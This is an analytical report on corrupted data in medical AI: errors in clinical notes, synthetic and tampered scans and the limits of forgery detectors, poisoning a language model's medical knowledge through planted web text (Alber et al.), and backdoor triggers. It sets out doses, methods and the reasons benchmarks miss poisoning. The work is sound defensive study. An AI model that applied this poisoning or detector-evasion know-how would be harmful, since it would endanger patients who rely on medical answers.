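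All of these errors were in drafts, whereas a training corpus would usually contain the signed notes. There is little evidence on which errors survive review. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one small example, in which six physicians worked with AI drafts. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error is not enough to estimate how often errors survive, but it shows that a fabricated procedure can remain in a note after a doctor reviews it.

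Omissions may be harder to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians tended to avoid drafts with more errors. A few subtle errors were more common in the drafts they used. These included failures to recognise that a patient needed more urgent care, but that difference was 1.1 percentage points, or only one or two of the 132 messages.

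Extensive editing doesn't guarantee a better note. In simulated consultations in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited AI-written notes, in many cases to shorten them, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care.

Shih worries that verification could become a rubber stamp, and He and colleagues worry that reviewers short of time will approve fluent drafts too readily. The audits of visit recordings that Dai and colleagues recommend would also test whether this happens.

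### Training on corrected drafts

Even a doctor's correct edit to an AI-written note can teach a later model to make things up. Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note from the recording of a visit, and the doctor adds a blood result that arrived an hour later. The note is accurate, but a model trained to produce it from the recording can learn to write down blood results that nobody mentioned.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of edited AI-written notes contain at least one change that the model's input does not support. The estimate is based on data from 30,000 visits recorded by an AI scribe. Most of the team had ties to Abridge, which sells an AI scribe and would benefit from a way to learn from its customers' corrections.

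Because real edits are not publicly available, the team built a partly synthetic dataset from 5,821 hospital stays. Three small language models drafted summaries from the earlier notes in each patient's record. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summaries clinicians had written. The team trained each small model on the edited versions of its own drafts.

After this training, the models' summaries were closer to the clinicians' but contained more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten of the hospital stays and judged the model's original summaries better supported in eight.

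Training on the clinicians' own summaries gave similar results, so AI writing can't be the whole explanation. The clinicians knew things that were not in the notes the model received.

The team then used GPT-5.5 to find the unsupported edits and reverse them before training. With this filter, the models still moved closer to the clinicians' summaries, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the filter's classification of edits as supported or unsupported matched the clinicians' in only 78% of cases for one model. A hospital could use the same method on its own notes, but only if it had kept the original draft and the model's input along with each signed note.

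### Synthetic records made on purpose

Synthetic data helped in the case of the filtered summaries, and researchers have other good reasons to create it. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) accepts that synthetic tables can help hospitals collaborate when privacy rules prevent them from sharing records, and that researchers can use synthetic data to simulate rare situations.

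They are more worried that people will treat synthetic patients as additional evidence. They give the example of 1,000 synthetic records generated from ten Native American patients. These contain no more information about Native Americans than the original ten records did, but a standard formula that treated them as 1,000 separate people would give a margin of error about ten times too small. Records generated from so few people can also reveal an unusual combination of traits that identifies one of them, even though synthetic records are meant to protect privacy.

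He et al. found that adding synthetic chest X-rays to real ones did not consistently improve classifiers trained to recognise diseases. They trained one set of classifiers on 1,000 real X-rays and another on the same X-rays plus 4,000 synthetic ones. When tested on 500 real X-rays, the second set was slightly better than the first at detecting some conditions and worse at detecting others.

The two experiments differ in what the synthetic data could add. The edited summaries contained details from real clinicians' notes that were missing from the drafts. The synthetic X-rays came from a generator trained only on other X-rays, so it could recombine what those images showed but could not add information from other patients.

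Koul and colleagues recommend clearly labelling synthetic data and using it only for exploratory work. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that this restriction may be too strict when developers can check the synthetic data against real records. Labels are useful either way because they let developers train a model with and without the synthetic data and test both versions on real patients.

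## Fabricated and altered scans: who can detect them

A developer can remove an unlabelled synthetic scan from a training corpus only if a person or a program recognises it as synthetic. Several teams have tested how well radiologists can do this, mostly with poor results.

### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested radiologists on tampered CT scans of the lungs. They built software that adds or removes a tumour by repainting a small part of a real scan and blending the change into the surrounding tissue.

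Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The software had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The other 20 were unaltered, ten with real cancer and ten healthy. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour, and thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They judged 94% of the scans with a removed tumour to be healthy. They made very few mistakes on the unaltered scans, so carelessness can't explain these errors.

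The team then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. The paper's results section gives 70% and 90%, apparently because it counts an AI screening program as a fourth reader. For added tumours, the three radiologists were wrong in nine of their 15 readings. The program was wrong on every altered scan, so including its five readings gives 14 out of 20, or 70%.

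The results after the warning are rough because there were only five scans of each kind. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours as fake, so training might help. The same radiologist later recognised all ten scans into which the team had simply pasted a tumour from another patient, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Tampering of this kind would be hard to find in a training corpus if it happened before the diagnosis. The radiologist's report would describe the added tumour, and a label taken from the report would match the image.

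### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

By 2025, anyone with access to ChatGPT could make a fake X-ray by describing it. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues tested how convincing such images are and published the results in *Radiology* in March 2026. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which owns the journal, describes the study in a press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

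The 17 radiologists came from 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years of experience. Half of the 264 X-rays were real. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) describes one set of 154 images of various body parts, with fakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another of 110 chest X-rays, with fakes made by RoentGen, a specialised generator from Stanford.

At first the radiologists did not know that any of the images were fake. They rated the technical quality of the images in the GPT-4o set, and the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 had spotted AI-generated images.

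The 41% cited in many reports of the study is the share of radiologists who noticed something odd, not the share of fake images they identified. A radiologist who noticed one odd image and one who noticed dozens would both count among the seven. AI or Not, a company promoting its own detector, wrongly said in a press release that radiologists had correctly identified only 41% of the fakes.

Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they classified 75% of the GPT-4o set and 70% of the RoentGen set correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. The scores of four general-purpose AI models varied similarly, from 57% to 85% on the GPT-4o set and from 52% to 89% on the RoentGen set. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the four on the set containing its own images, but its accuracy fell from 85.1% there to 75.5% on the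 RoentGen set (Hall, 2026, *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*).

Tordjman said that fake X-rays "often look too perfect". The radiologists mentioned overly smooth bones with an even outer layer in 47% of cases, uniform grain in 35%, and slightly unnatural soft tissue in 30%. Other signs were very straight spines, symmetrical lungs, and clean fractures, often on only one side of the bone.

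Radiologists' accuracy in detecting fakes was not linked to their years of experience, although specialists in bones and joints did better than their colleagues. Practice teaches radiologists to recognize signs of disease, but a good fake shows the same signs, so more practice may not help them detect it.

The tests took place between April and August 2025. Newer models have since replaced the generators and the AI models in the study, so the visual signs may already be out of date.

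### Tests with newer generators

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated fake chest X-rays with two later models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and a Gemini 3 image model from Google. Four radiologists looked at 320 real X-rays and 1,280 fakes, one at a time, and judged whether each was real. They recognised only 45.0% of the fakes, but accepted 92.4% of the real images.

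Those two figures average 68.7%, not far below the 70% to 75% in Tordjman's study. So the newer fakes may be only a little harder to recognise. These four radiologists didn't know that four-fifths of the images were fake, and may simply have been more reluctant to call an image fake.

The radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes that the generators made from a written description alone. They caught only 34.0% when the generators also received a real, healthy X-ray from a patient of similar age and the same sex, and added the disease to it. The radiologists later saw the fakes of this second kind that they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease, and picked out about four-fifths of them. However, an archive doesn't have a matching real X-ray for every suspect image.

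A much larger survey by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh had a more encouraging result. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that 182 radiologists recognised 75.0% of the fakes and 83.4% of the real images. Experience again made no difference, and radiologists with a relevant specialty did only slightly better than the others. The radiologists found CT and MRI images harder than X-rays and ultrasound, though the differences were not statistically significant.

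The survey appeared in July 2026 but provides little evidence about current generators. The fakes came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model that the researchers had tuned on 20 to 30 reference images, according to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*.

Even specialised generators that predate the latest models could fool radiologists. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists had the option of saying they didn't know which image was synthetic, and they used it about 42% of the time. When they chose an image, they were right 50.4% of the time.

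### How automated detectors work

A program can look for traces too faint for people to see, or ones that people ignore because they have nothing to do with disease. Most detectors use one or more of three kinds of trace.

Some detectors examine noise, the fine grain that a real scanner leaves in an image. To separate grain from anatomy, a detector can subtract each pixel's brightness from that of its neighbours. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and three of its neighbours have 103, 98 and 101, the differences are 3, −2 and 1. The organ almost disappears, leaving mostly texture. Neighbouring pixels tend to be related differently in generated images than in real scans, and a repainted area may not match the grain around it.

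Other detectors split the image into frequencies, as one might split a sound into low and high notes. Broad shapes such as a lung are low frequencies, and sharp edges and grain are high ones. *CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spectrum of real CT slices fades smoothly towards the high frequencies, while that of generated slices has streaks and uneven patches. One cause, which *VendorBench-100* (2026) describes for AI-generated images in general, is that many generators enlarge a small image, which leaves regular patterns.

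A third approach measures reconstruction error. The detector passes the suspect image through a generative model and compares the result with the original. Such a model can often reproduce an AI-generated image more closely than a real one, because the generated image already fits the patterns the model uses. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for medical images that runs a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, on the suspect scan. The method is unsupervised, so it doesn't need known forgeries to learn from.

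### Unfamiliar generators

Detectors trained on known fakes do extremely well on fakes from the same generator but can fail on fakes from others. Li, Tan and colleagues trained several detectors on 23,000 real CT slices and 23,000 fakes from one generator, then tested them on ten generators, using equal numbers of real and fake slices. A standard image classifier scored 99.98% on the generator it had seen. On five of the others, including the tumour software from the 2019 experiment, it scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

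The team's own detector, which combines noise and frequency traces at several image sizes, averaged 96.0% and never fell below 80%, a large improvement. However, all the real slices used in training and testing came from one public collection, so the score doesn't measure how often the detector would raise false alarms at another hospital.

Two peer-reviewed studies found smaller drops. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) built a detector for six types of medical image. Its accuracy averaged 91.6% on fakes from 12 generators and was 86.6% on a generator it had never seen. Three medical specialists scored between 68% and 74% on samples from the same dataset.

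*MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs in which AI image editors had added or removed a lesion. The team's detector, which marks the suspicious area before giving a verdict, was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for Google's general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro. When the team left four of the ten editors out of the training data, the detector's accuracy fell to 93.9%. The test still included images from the six editors it had trained on, so its accuracy on the four new ones alone was probably lower.

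### False alarms on genuine scans

A detector can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false alarms. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes an existing detector that caught 99% of forgeries but also labeled 40% of authentic scans as forged. The detector's accuracy fell to 59% on images that had been resized, printed and recompressed, as happens when medical images circulate.

Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, tested what would happen if a research archive screened chest X-rays on arrival. They trained a detector on genuine X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and on fakes from one generator. They used another 3,000 genuine NIH images to set its threshold to flag about 5% of real X-rays.

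On new images from the NIH collection, the detector flagged 4.8% of the real X-rays and 93.5% of 5,000 fakes from a generator it hadn't seen. But on genuine X-rays from a different collection, at Indiana University, it wrongly flagged 568 of 957, or 59.4%.

Another version of the detector that used a medical image model flagged only 15.9% of the Indiana X-rays, so a better design helps, but that is still three times the intended rate. The detectors had partly learned what NIH images look like and tended to flag images that looked different. Chen and colleagues' detector had a similar problem. When Shahriyar and colleagues tested it on 300 genuine NIH X-rays, it classified 178 as fake.

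Even saving an image differently can cause a detector to make errors. After the team compressed genuine NIH X-rays as JPEG files at medium quality, the detector flagged 82% of them as fake. Setting a new threshold for compressed images reduced this to 6.5%, but the detector then caught fewer than half of the fakes from the unfamiliar generator. Many public datasets consist of compressed copies, so this problem would be common.

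The researchers also added an automated check of image quality. Together, the two checks let through 152 of the 5,000 fakes but rejected 28.8% of the genuine NIH images. The quality check passed 47.5% of X-rays taken from front to back, the usual direction for portable bedside machines, compared with 83.1% of those taken from back to front. Patients X-rayed in bed are often too ill to stand, so an archive that used this check would lose images of many of its sickest patients.

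Such checks cannot prove that an examination took place, because a perfect fake would contain no trace to find. Shahriyar and colleagues therefore want archives to separately verify where an image came from, while Tordjman's team recommends that hospitals add watermarks and digital signatures when they take the image.

### Screening an archive of a million images

Detectors also have to find fakes that are presumably far rarer in a real archive than in the tests above, though their actual share is unknown. In those tests, between half and four-fifths of the images in each set were fake, except in the sets that contained only genuine images.

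Suppose an archive holds one million images and 1% of them, or 10,000, are fake. A checker that correctly classifies 75% of the real images and 75% of the fakes, about as accurate as the radiologists in Tordjman's study, will flag 7,500 of the fakes and miss 2,500. It will also flag a quarter of the 990,000 real images, or 247,500. Only 2.9% of the 255,000 flagged images will be fake.

In general, if a share *p* of the images is fake, and the checker flags a share *s* of the fakes and a share *f* of the real images, the share of flagged images that are fake is

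*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to some of the results above, with *p* at 1%.

| Checker | Real images flagged | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Share of flagged images that are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right 75% of the time | 247,500 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 2.9% |
| Radiologists in Wang and colleagues | about 75,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 5.6% |
| Shahriyar and colleagues' detector, NIH images | about 47,500 | 9,350 | 650 | 16% |
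| The same detector, Indiana images | about 588,000 | 9,350 | 650 | 1.6% |
| Right 99% of the time | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 | 50% |

The Indiana row is accurate only if the detector would catch the same share of fakes there as it did among the NIH images, which nobody has tested. If one image in 100 were fake, a checker that is right 99% of the time would still be wrong on half of the images it flags. If one in 1,000 were fake, it would be wrong on about 91% of them.

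At one minute per image, radiologists would need 4,250 hours to review the 255,000 flagged images by hand. The first two rows of the table show their accuracy.

A developer could instead delete everything the checker flags, since a developer, unlike a fraud investigator, doesn't have to prove that a particular image is fake. Deleting the 255,000 flagged images would leave 745,000, of which 2,500 would be fake, so the share of fakes would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. Losing a quarter of the archive might be acceptable if the checker's mistakes were random, but they probably wouldn't be, given what happened to the Indiana images and the bedside X-rays. A model trained on the remaining images could work badly for whole hospitals or for very sick patients.

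### Whether fakes have reached training data

There appears to be no documented case of a fabricated or altered scan in the training corpus of a clinical model. Wang and colleagues list contaminated datasets among the risks of realistic fakes but don't describe an actual case. Chen and colleagues write that manipulated scans are "not merely hypothetical", but they then list only possible uses, such as insurance fraud and malpractice disputes.

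The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Few developers seem to look for fakes, and a search with the tools above would turn up far more false alarms than forgeries. Harsy and colleagues discarded thousands of scans that weren't of humans, but they found them because the images looked unusual, and a convincing fake would look normal.

Researchers have also put many fake images online for good reasons. The public collection SynthCheX has 75,649 generated chest X-rays. Chen and colleagues released their dataset, which includes 60,000 edited images, and Mirsky and colleagues published their altered CT scans.

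These collections come with accurate descriptions of what they contain, but their images get copied into other datasets. The test set that Li, Tan and colleagues assembled includes 1,622 slices made with the 2019 tumour software, which they took from another team's dataset. They kept track of the source, but someone less careful could merge the same files into a collection of patients' scans, as people have done with the stroke table from Kaggle, and the description would be lost.

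### What a model would learn from them

A small number of fakes spread across many diagnoses would probably do little harm. If 1% of the images for every disease are fake, the model can still learn what real patients look like from the other 99%. Even when He and colleagues trained classifiers on four synthetic X-rays for every real one, the effects were only mixed.

Realistic tampering might not mislead a model that only learns to describe images. If someone adds a convincing tumour to a scan and the scan is labelled "tumour", the label is false for that patient, but the image still shows roughly what a tumour looks like. The harm would be greater for a model that predicts what happens later. A healthy person whose scan was altered this way may live for decades without treatment, and a model trained on that record would learn that such tumours are less dangerous than they are.

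Fakes are more worrying when they all have the same label, because the model can learn to recognise the fakes instead of the disease. The traces in fake images are easy to learn. Shahriyar and colleagues found that a simple classifier using six statistics about an image's pixels caught more than half of the fakes from each of two generators. Signs of disease can be subtler. A collapsed lung, for example, may show up only as a thin line near the edge of the chest.

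Suppose an archive has 50 genuine X-rays of a rare disease, and somebody adds 200 fakes, all labelled with that disease. In the worst case, the model learns only the grain of the fakes. It would then find about 80% of the supposed cases in a held-out test from the same archive, but no cases in a clinic, where the X-rays are genuine. It would also raise almost no false alarms in the test, because the healthy patients' X-rays don't have that grain.

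A real model would probably learn something from the 50 genuine cases, so it would fail less completely, but its held-out score would still be far too high. An attacker poisoning the data would choose this arrangement, and other experiments have measured how many images an attacker needs. It could also happen by accident, since developers often generate extra images for diseases that have too few real ones. Testing the model on X-rays taken before AI image generators existed would expose the problem, if the older archive has enough cases of the disease.

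## False medical text planted in a web corpus

Chatbots that answer medical questions learn much of their medicine from general text about diseases and treatments, a lot of it copied from the web. A false sentence in that text can affect the answer given to anyone who asks, even though it doesn't misdescribe a particular patient. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how little false text is enough to make a language model's medical answers more harmful.

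### The medical content of The Pile

The team used The Pile, a public text corpus that many developers have used to train language models. It combines 22 smaller collections, including US patents, emails from Enron, and two collections from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical research.

Alber and colleagues sorted the collections by whether anyone vets the text. They classed 15 as stable and the other seven as vulnerable, because people can add text to them with little or no checking. The vulnerable ones include discussion sites, YouTube subtitles and Common Crawl, which copies pages from the open web.

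The researchers then searched The Pile for 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology news site TechSpot reports that they found more than 14 million mentions, and that about 4.5% of all documents contained at least one. The vulnerable collections held 27.4% of the medical concepts, according to a summary by the software company AMPLYFI. If that is a share of the mentions, it comes to about 3.8 million. PubMed supplied most of the rest.

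The 27.4% figure measures how much of the text is open to tampering, not how much is false. Even the stable collections can contain errors. The team classed Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, but conceded that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. PubMed includes papers that recommend treatments doctors have since abandoned.

### Seven small models

In each of the three fields, the team chose ten topics to attack and kept the others as controls. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write 5,000 false articles on each target topic. They then trained seven models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters (weights). One model was trained on clean text. The other six included two for each field, one with false articles making up 0.5% of its training text and one with 1%.

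The supplement to the study specifies an average of 5,242 false tokens in each batch of about a million, which is 0.5% of all the text. TechSpot instead describes the study's percentages as shares of the text on a field, which would mean much less false text.

Each model was trained on 31.4 billion tokens, so at the lower dose about 157 million of them were false. The articles for one field contained about 30 million tokens, so the model must have been trained on each article about five times.

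The team also tried much lower doses and trained larger, 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. For these models, a dose of 0.001% is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles.

The team tested the models by giving them the opening of a sentence, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and letting them continue. Reviewers judged whether hundreds of these passages could harm a patient, without knowing which model had written each one.

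### The result at 0.001%

The heavily poisoned models produced more harmful text, both on the topics that the false articles targeted and on other medical topics. The smallest share of false text that caused a statistically significant increase was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model.

TechSpot reports that just over 7% of that model's answers contained incorrect information. A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, says that harmful answers increased by 4.8%. If both figures describe the same answers and the 4.8% means percentage points, the clean model's rate was a little over 2%:

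| Model | Harmful answers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Clean (implied by the other figures) | a little over 20 |
| 0.001% false text | a little over 70 |

The poisoning seems to have roughly tripled a fairly small risk, from about 2.2% to 7%. The 4.8% increase could instead be relative, from about 6.7% to 7%, but that would be three extra harmful answers in every 1,000, which a review of a few hundred passages could not have detected.

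A dose below 0.001% is not necessarily safe, since its effect might just have been too small for the review to pick up.

### Why the benchmark scores did not fall

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 1,273 | Answer multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams |
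| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Answer multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Read a research abstract and answer yes, no or maybe |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 272 | Answer multiple-choice questions |
| MMLU professional medicine | 265 | Answer multiple-choice questions |

Few of these questions would have been about the attacked topics. MedMCQA covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, and if its questions were spread evenly, about 21 of the 4,183 would concern any ten of them. If a clean model answers eight of those 21 correctly and the poison makes it miss all eight, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points. Exams probably have more questions on common topics such as stroke, but even five times as many would lower the score by only about one point. In a test with 272 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by several points.

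Multiple-choice questions can also miss false claims that a model has learned, because a question can expose a claim only if it affects the choice between the options. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work, one of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A model that had learned this claim could still pick the right diagnosis from a list, and exam writers have little reason to offer surgery without anaesthesia as an option. PubMedQA supplies the abstract along with the question, so it mostly tests reading.

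The models' small size may be another reason. Models this small probably guess the answers to many exam questions, so their scores have little room to fall.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a similar result in a larger model, though. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, they trained a newer model with 9 billion parameters on false statements about the spleen, and trained a control copy on matching true statements. On the full MMLU benchmark, which has 14,042 questions across 57 subjects, the poisoned model scored only 0.2 percentage points below the control. A developer who tested the poisoned model before and after training would have seen its score fall by 8 percentage points, but training on the true statements lowered the score by almost as much.

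### Checking answers against known medical relations

Because the benchmarks could not identify a poisoned model, Alber and colleagues built a program that checks each answer against a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts linked by their relations. Software compiled the graph, called BIOS, from PubMed papers. The team used a version with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".

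To check an answer, GPT-4 first breaks it into statements of the same form. A second model then matches their wording to the graph's, for example "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". The program looks up each statement and treats it as false if the graph doesn't contain it. Negative statements need an extra step because the graph lists almost only positive relations. For "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program looks up whether aspirin treats that kind of stroke, finds no such relation, and reverses the result, so the statement counts as true.

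The program flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages in the team's test. This share is called recall. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, which is its precision. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 85.7%.

The program's high F1 score of 85.7% does not count the harmless passages it correctly leaves alone. The supplement gives enough information to estimate how many passages were harmful. The program's accuracy was 78.1%, so it made 219 mistakes per 1,000 passages. If *H* of the 1,000 were harmful, it missed 0.081*H* and, given its precision of 80.3%, wrongly flagged about 0.225*H*. These add up to 219 only if *H* is about 715.

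The other 285 passages were harmless, and the program flagged about 161 of them, or 56%. Harmful passages were so common in this test that a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 83%.

In ordinary use, harmful answers would be much rarer. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, as with the model poisoned at 0.001%, the program would catch 64 of them and also flag about 525 harmless ones, so only one flag in nine would be correct. The program did better when people extracted the statements by hand instead of using GPT-4, flagging about 22% of harmless passages by the same arithmetic.

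The choice of graph also affects the results. The team tried a larger medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it contained so few relations other than synonyms that they could use it to recognise only about 11% of true, harmless statements. The F1 score for whole passages was still 81.8%.

### What the graph cannot judge

A graph compiled from published papers doesn't include later discoveries. If a new trial shows that an old drug treats a new disease, the program will label a correct statement of that result as false until somebody updates the graph. The graph can also contain errors from the papers used to compile it.

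The graph has no information about individual patients. In the earlier example, a man with chest pain has a claim that lists a heart attack he didn't have. A good graph would contain the true relation "a heart attack may cause chest pain", but no one can tell from it whether this man had a heart attack. Nearly all the false records in hospital and insurance data are like this. The catheters, upcoded diagnoses and invented examinations are all medically possible, and they are false only because they didn't happen to that patient.

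The simple links also leave out dose, timing and severity. A drug may treat a disease at one dose and kill the patient at ten times that dose, but a "may treat" link doesn't distinguish between the two doses.

### Limits of the experiment

The models were very small by today's standards, and the team studied only one corpus. The researchers trained their own models, although NYU Langone's page incorrectly says that they injected misinformation into popular ones such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They also fed the false articles directly into training, so the articles never passed through the filters that developers use to clean web text.

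Unlike commercial chatbots, the models had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The team tried three remedies on poisoned 4-billion-parameter models: asking for safe, evidence-based answers; supplying the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts; and training the models further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm.

These results are weak evidence that the remedies don't work. As the team acknowledges, a model that has never learned to follow instructions is unlikely to follow a request for safe answers. The team also tested the first two remedies at the 0.001% dose, where so few answers were harmful to begin with that only a large sample could have shown an improvement.

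### Later experiments

No one appears to have repeated the whole study, with its blinded review, on a large current model, but several later experiments address parts of it.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested how planted text affects a model after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches it to respond as an assistant. They trained models from scratch on web text containing small amounts of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model preferred a statement favouring the promoted company to the same statement with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

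| Model and stage | Clean | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million parameters, before tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, before tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The lowest dose at first affected the larger model more than the smaller one, but tuning removed most of the effect. This result is more encouraging than the one Alber and colleagues got with medical questions. But the effect here was a preference between two companies, not a harmful medical answer, and Tian and Rizoiu cite earlier work in which some effects of poisoning survived both instruction tuning and later training on human preferences.

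In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether further training on false statements would change the answers of models that had already learned the correct facts. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on text about a few dozen well-known facts, with some of the statements falsified. For example, they replaced insomnia with narcolepsy as the word for being unable to sleep. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% when half were false, and more than 55% when at least 90% were false. The models became worse at commonsense reasoning, but their scores on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people want, hardly changed.

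This need not contradict the result at 0.001%, because Churina and colleagues measured false statements as a share of the text about those facts, whereas Alber and colleagues measured them as a share of the whole corpus. A million false tokens are only 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus, but they could be a large part of its text about one rare drug. Whether the share or the number of false documents matters more is a separate question. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that about 250 documents were enough for one type of attack at every model size it tested.

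Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment casts doubt on repairing a model by teaching it the correct fact. They first trained a model on false capital cities, then on the true ones. When asked directly, the model now preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. They then had a simple program try to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. The program was right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With a control model that had never learned the false capitals, the program was right 88.4% of the time.

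The result comes from three training runs of one model, and most of the damage disappeared when the false statements were added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Nobody seems to have tried the same test with drugs or diagnoses. But the result suggests that a developer who corrects a false medical fact should also test decisions that depend on it, such as which patients should get a drug.

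### Bixonimania, an invented disease

The experiments above took place on researchers' own computers. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tried something similar on the public internet. Her team invented a condition called bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

In early 2024, scientists published two blog posts and two preprints about a disease they had invented, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints were full of obvious jokes. One included a statement that it was entirely made up, and the authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

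In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, however, Osmanovic Thunström said that chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more common explanations such as allergies and conjunctivitis.

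She had designed the experiment to show students how text from the web ends up in training data. But many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat a false page without having been trained on it. These chatbots were describing the disease within a few months of its invention, and developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model. This timing suggests that live search explains at least some of the answers, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

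Asking the same questions with web search turned off would have been one way to find out. A model that still described bixonimania as real would probably have learned about it in training. The test would be harder to interpret now, because newer models may have learned from the news coverage that the disease is a hoax.

The preprint server has removed both papers, so a chatbot that relies on live search can no longer find them there. The removal does not change a model that has already learned from them, so that model needs a different remedy.

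False text can also reach a model through a user's prompt. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which nine language models received more than a million prompts, some containing realistic hospital notes with false claims inserted. The models often repeated the claims, but this shows only that they accepted false text in a prompt.

A paper in a peer-reviewed journal later cited one of the bixonimania preprints and described the disease as an emerging condition. Alber and colleagues would presumably have classed such a journal as a stable source. Their knowledge graph does not contain bixonimania, so it would probably have flagged the disease as false. For the same reason, it would have rejected a correct description of COVID-19 in January 2020.

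## How many poisoned records it takes, and who could insert them

For one kind of attack, the number of poisoned records seems to matter more than their share of the training data, so a larger corpus gives little protection. A few hundred false records could therefore affect even a model trained on 100 million patient records.

Security researchers call this attack a backdoor. The poisoned records pair an unusual cue, such as a phrase that appears nowhere else, with a behaviour the attacker wants. A model trained on them behaves normally until the cue appears in its input.

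### The 250-document experiment

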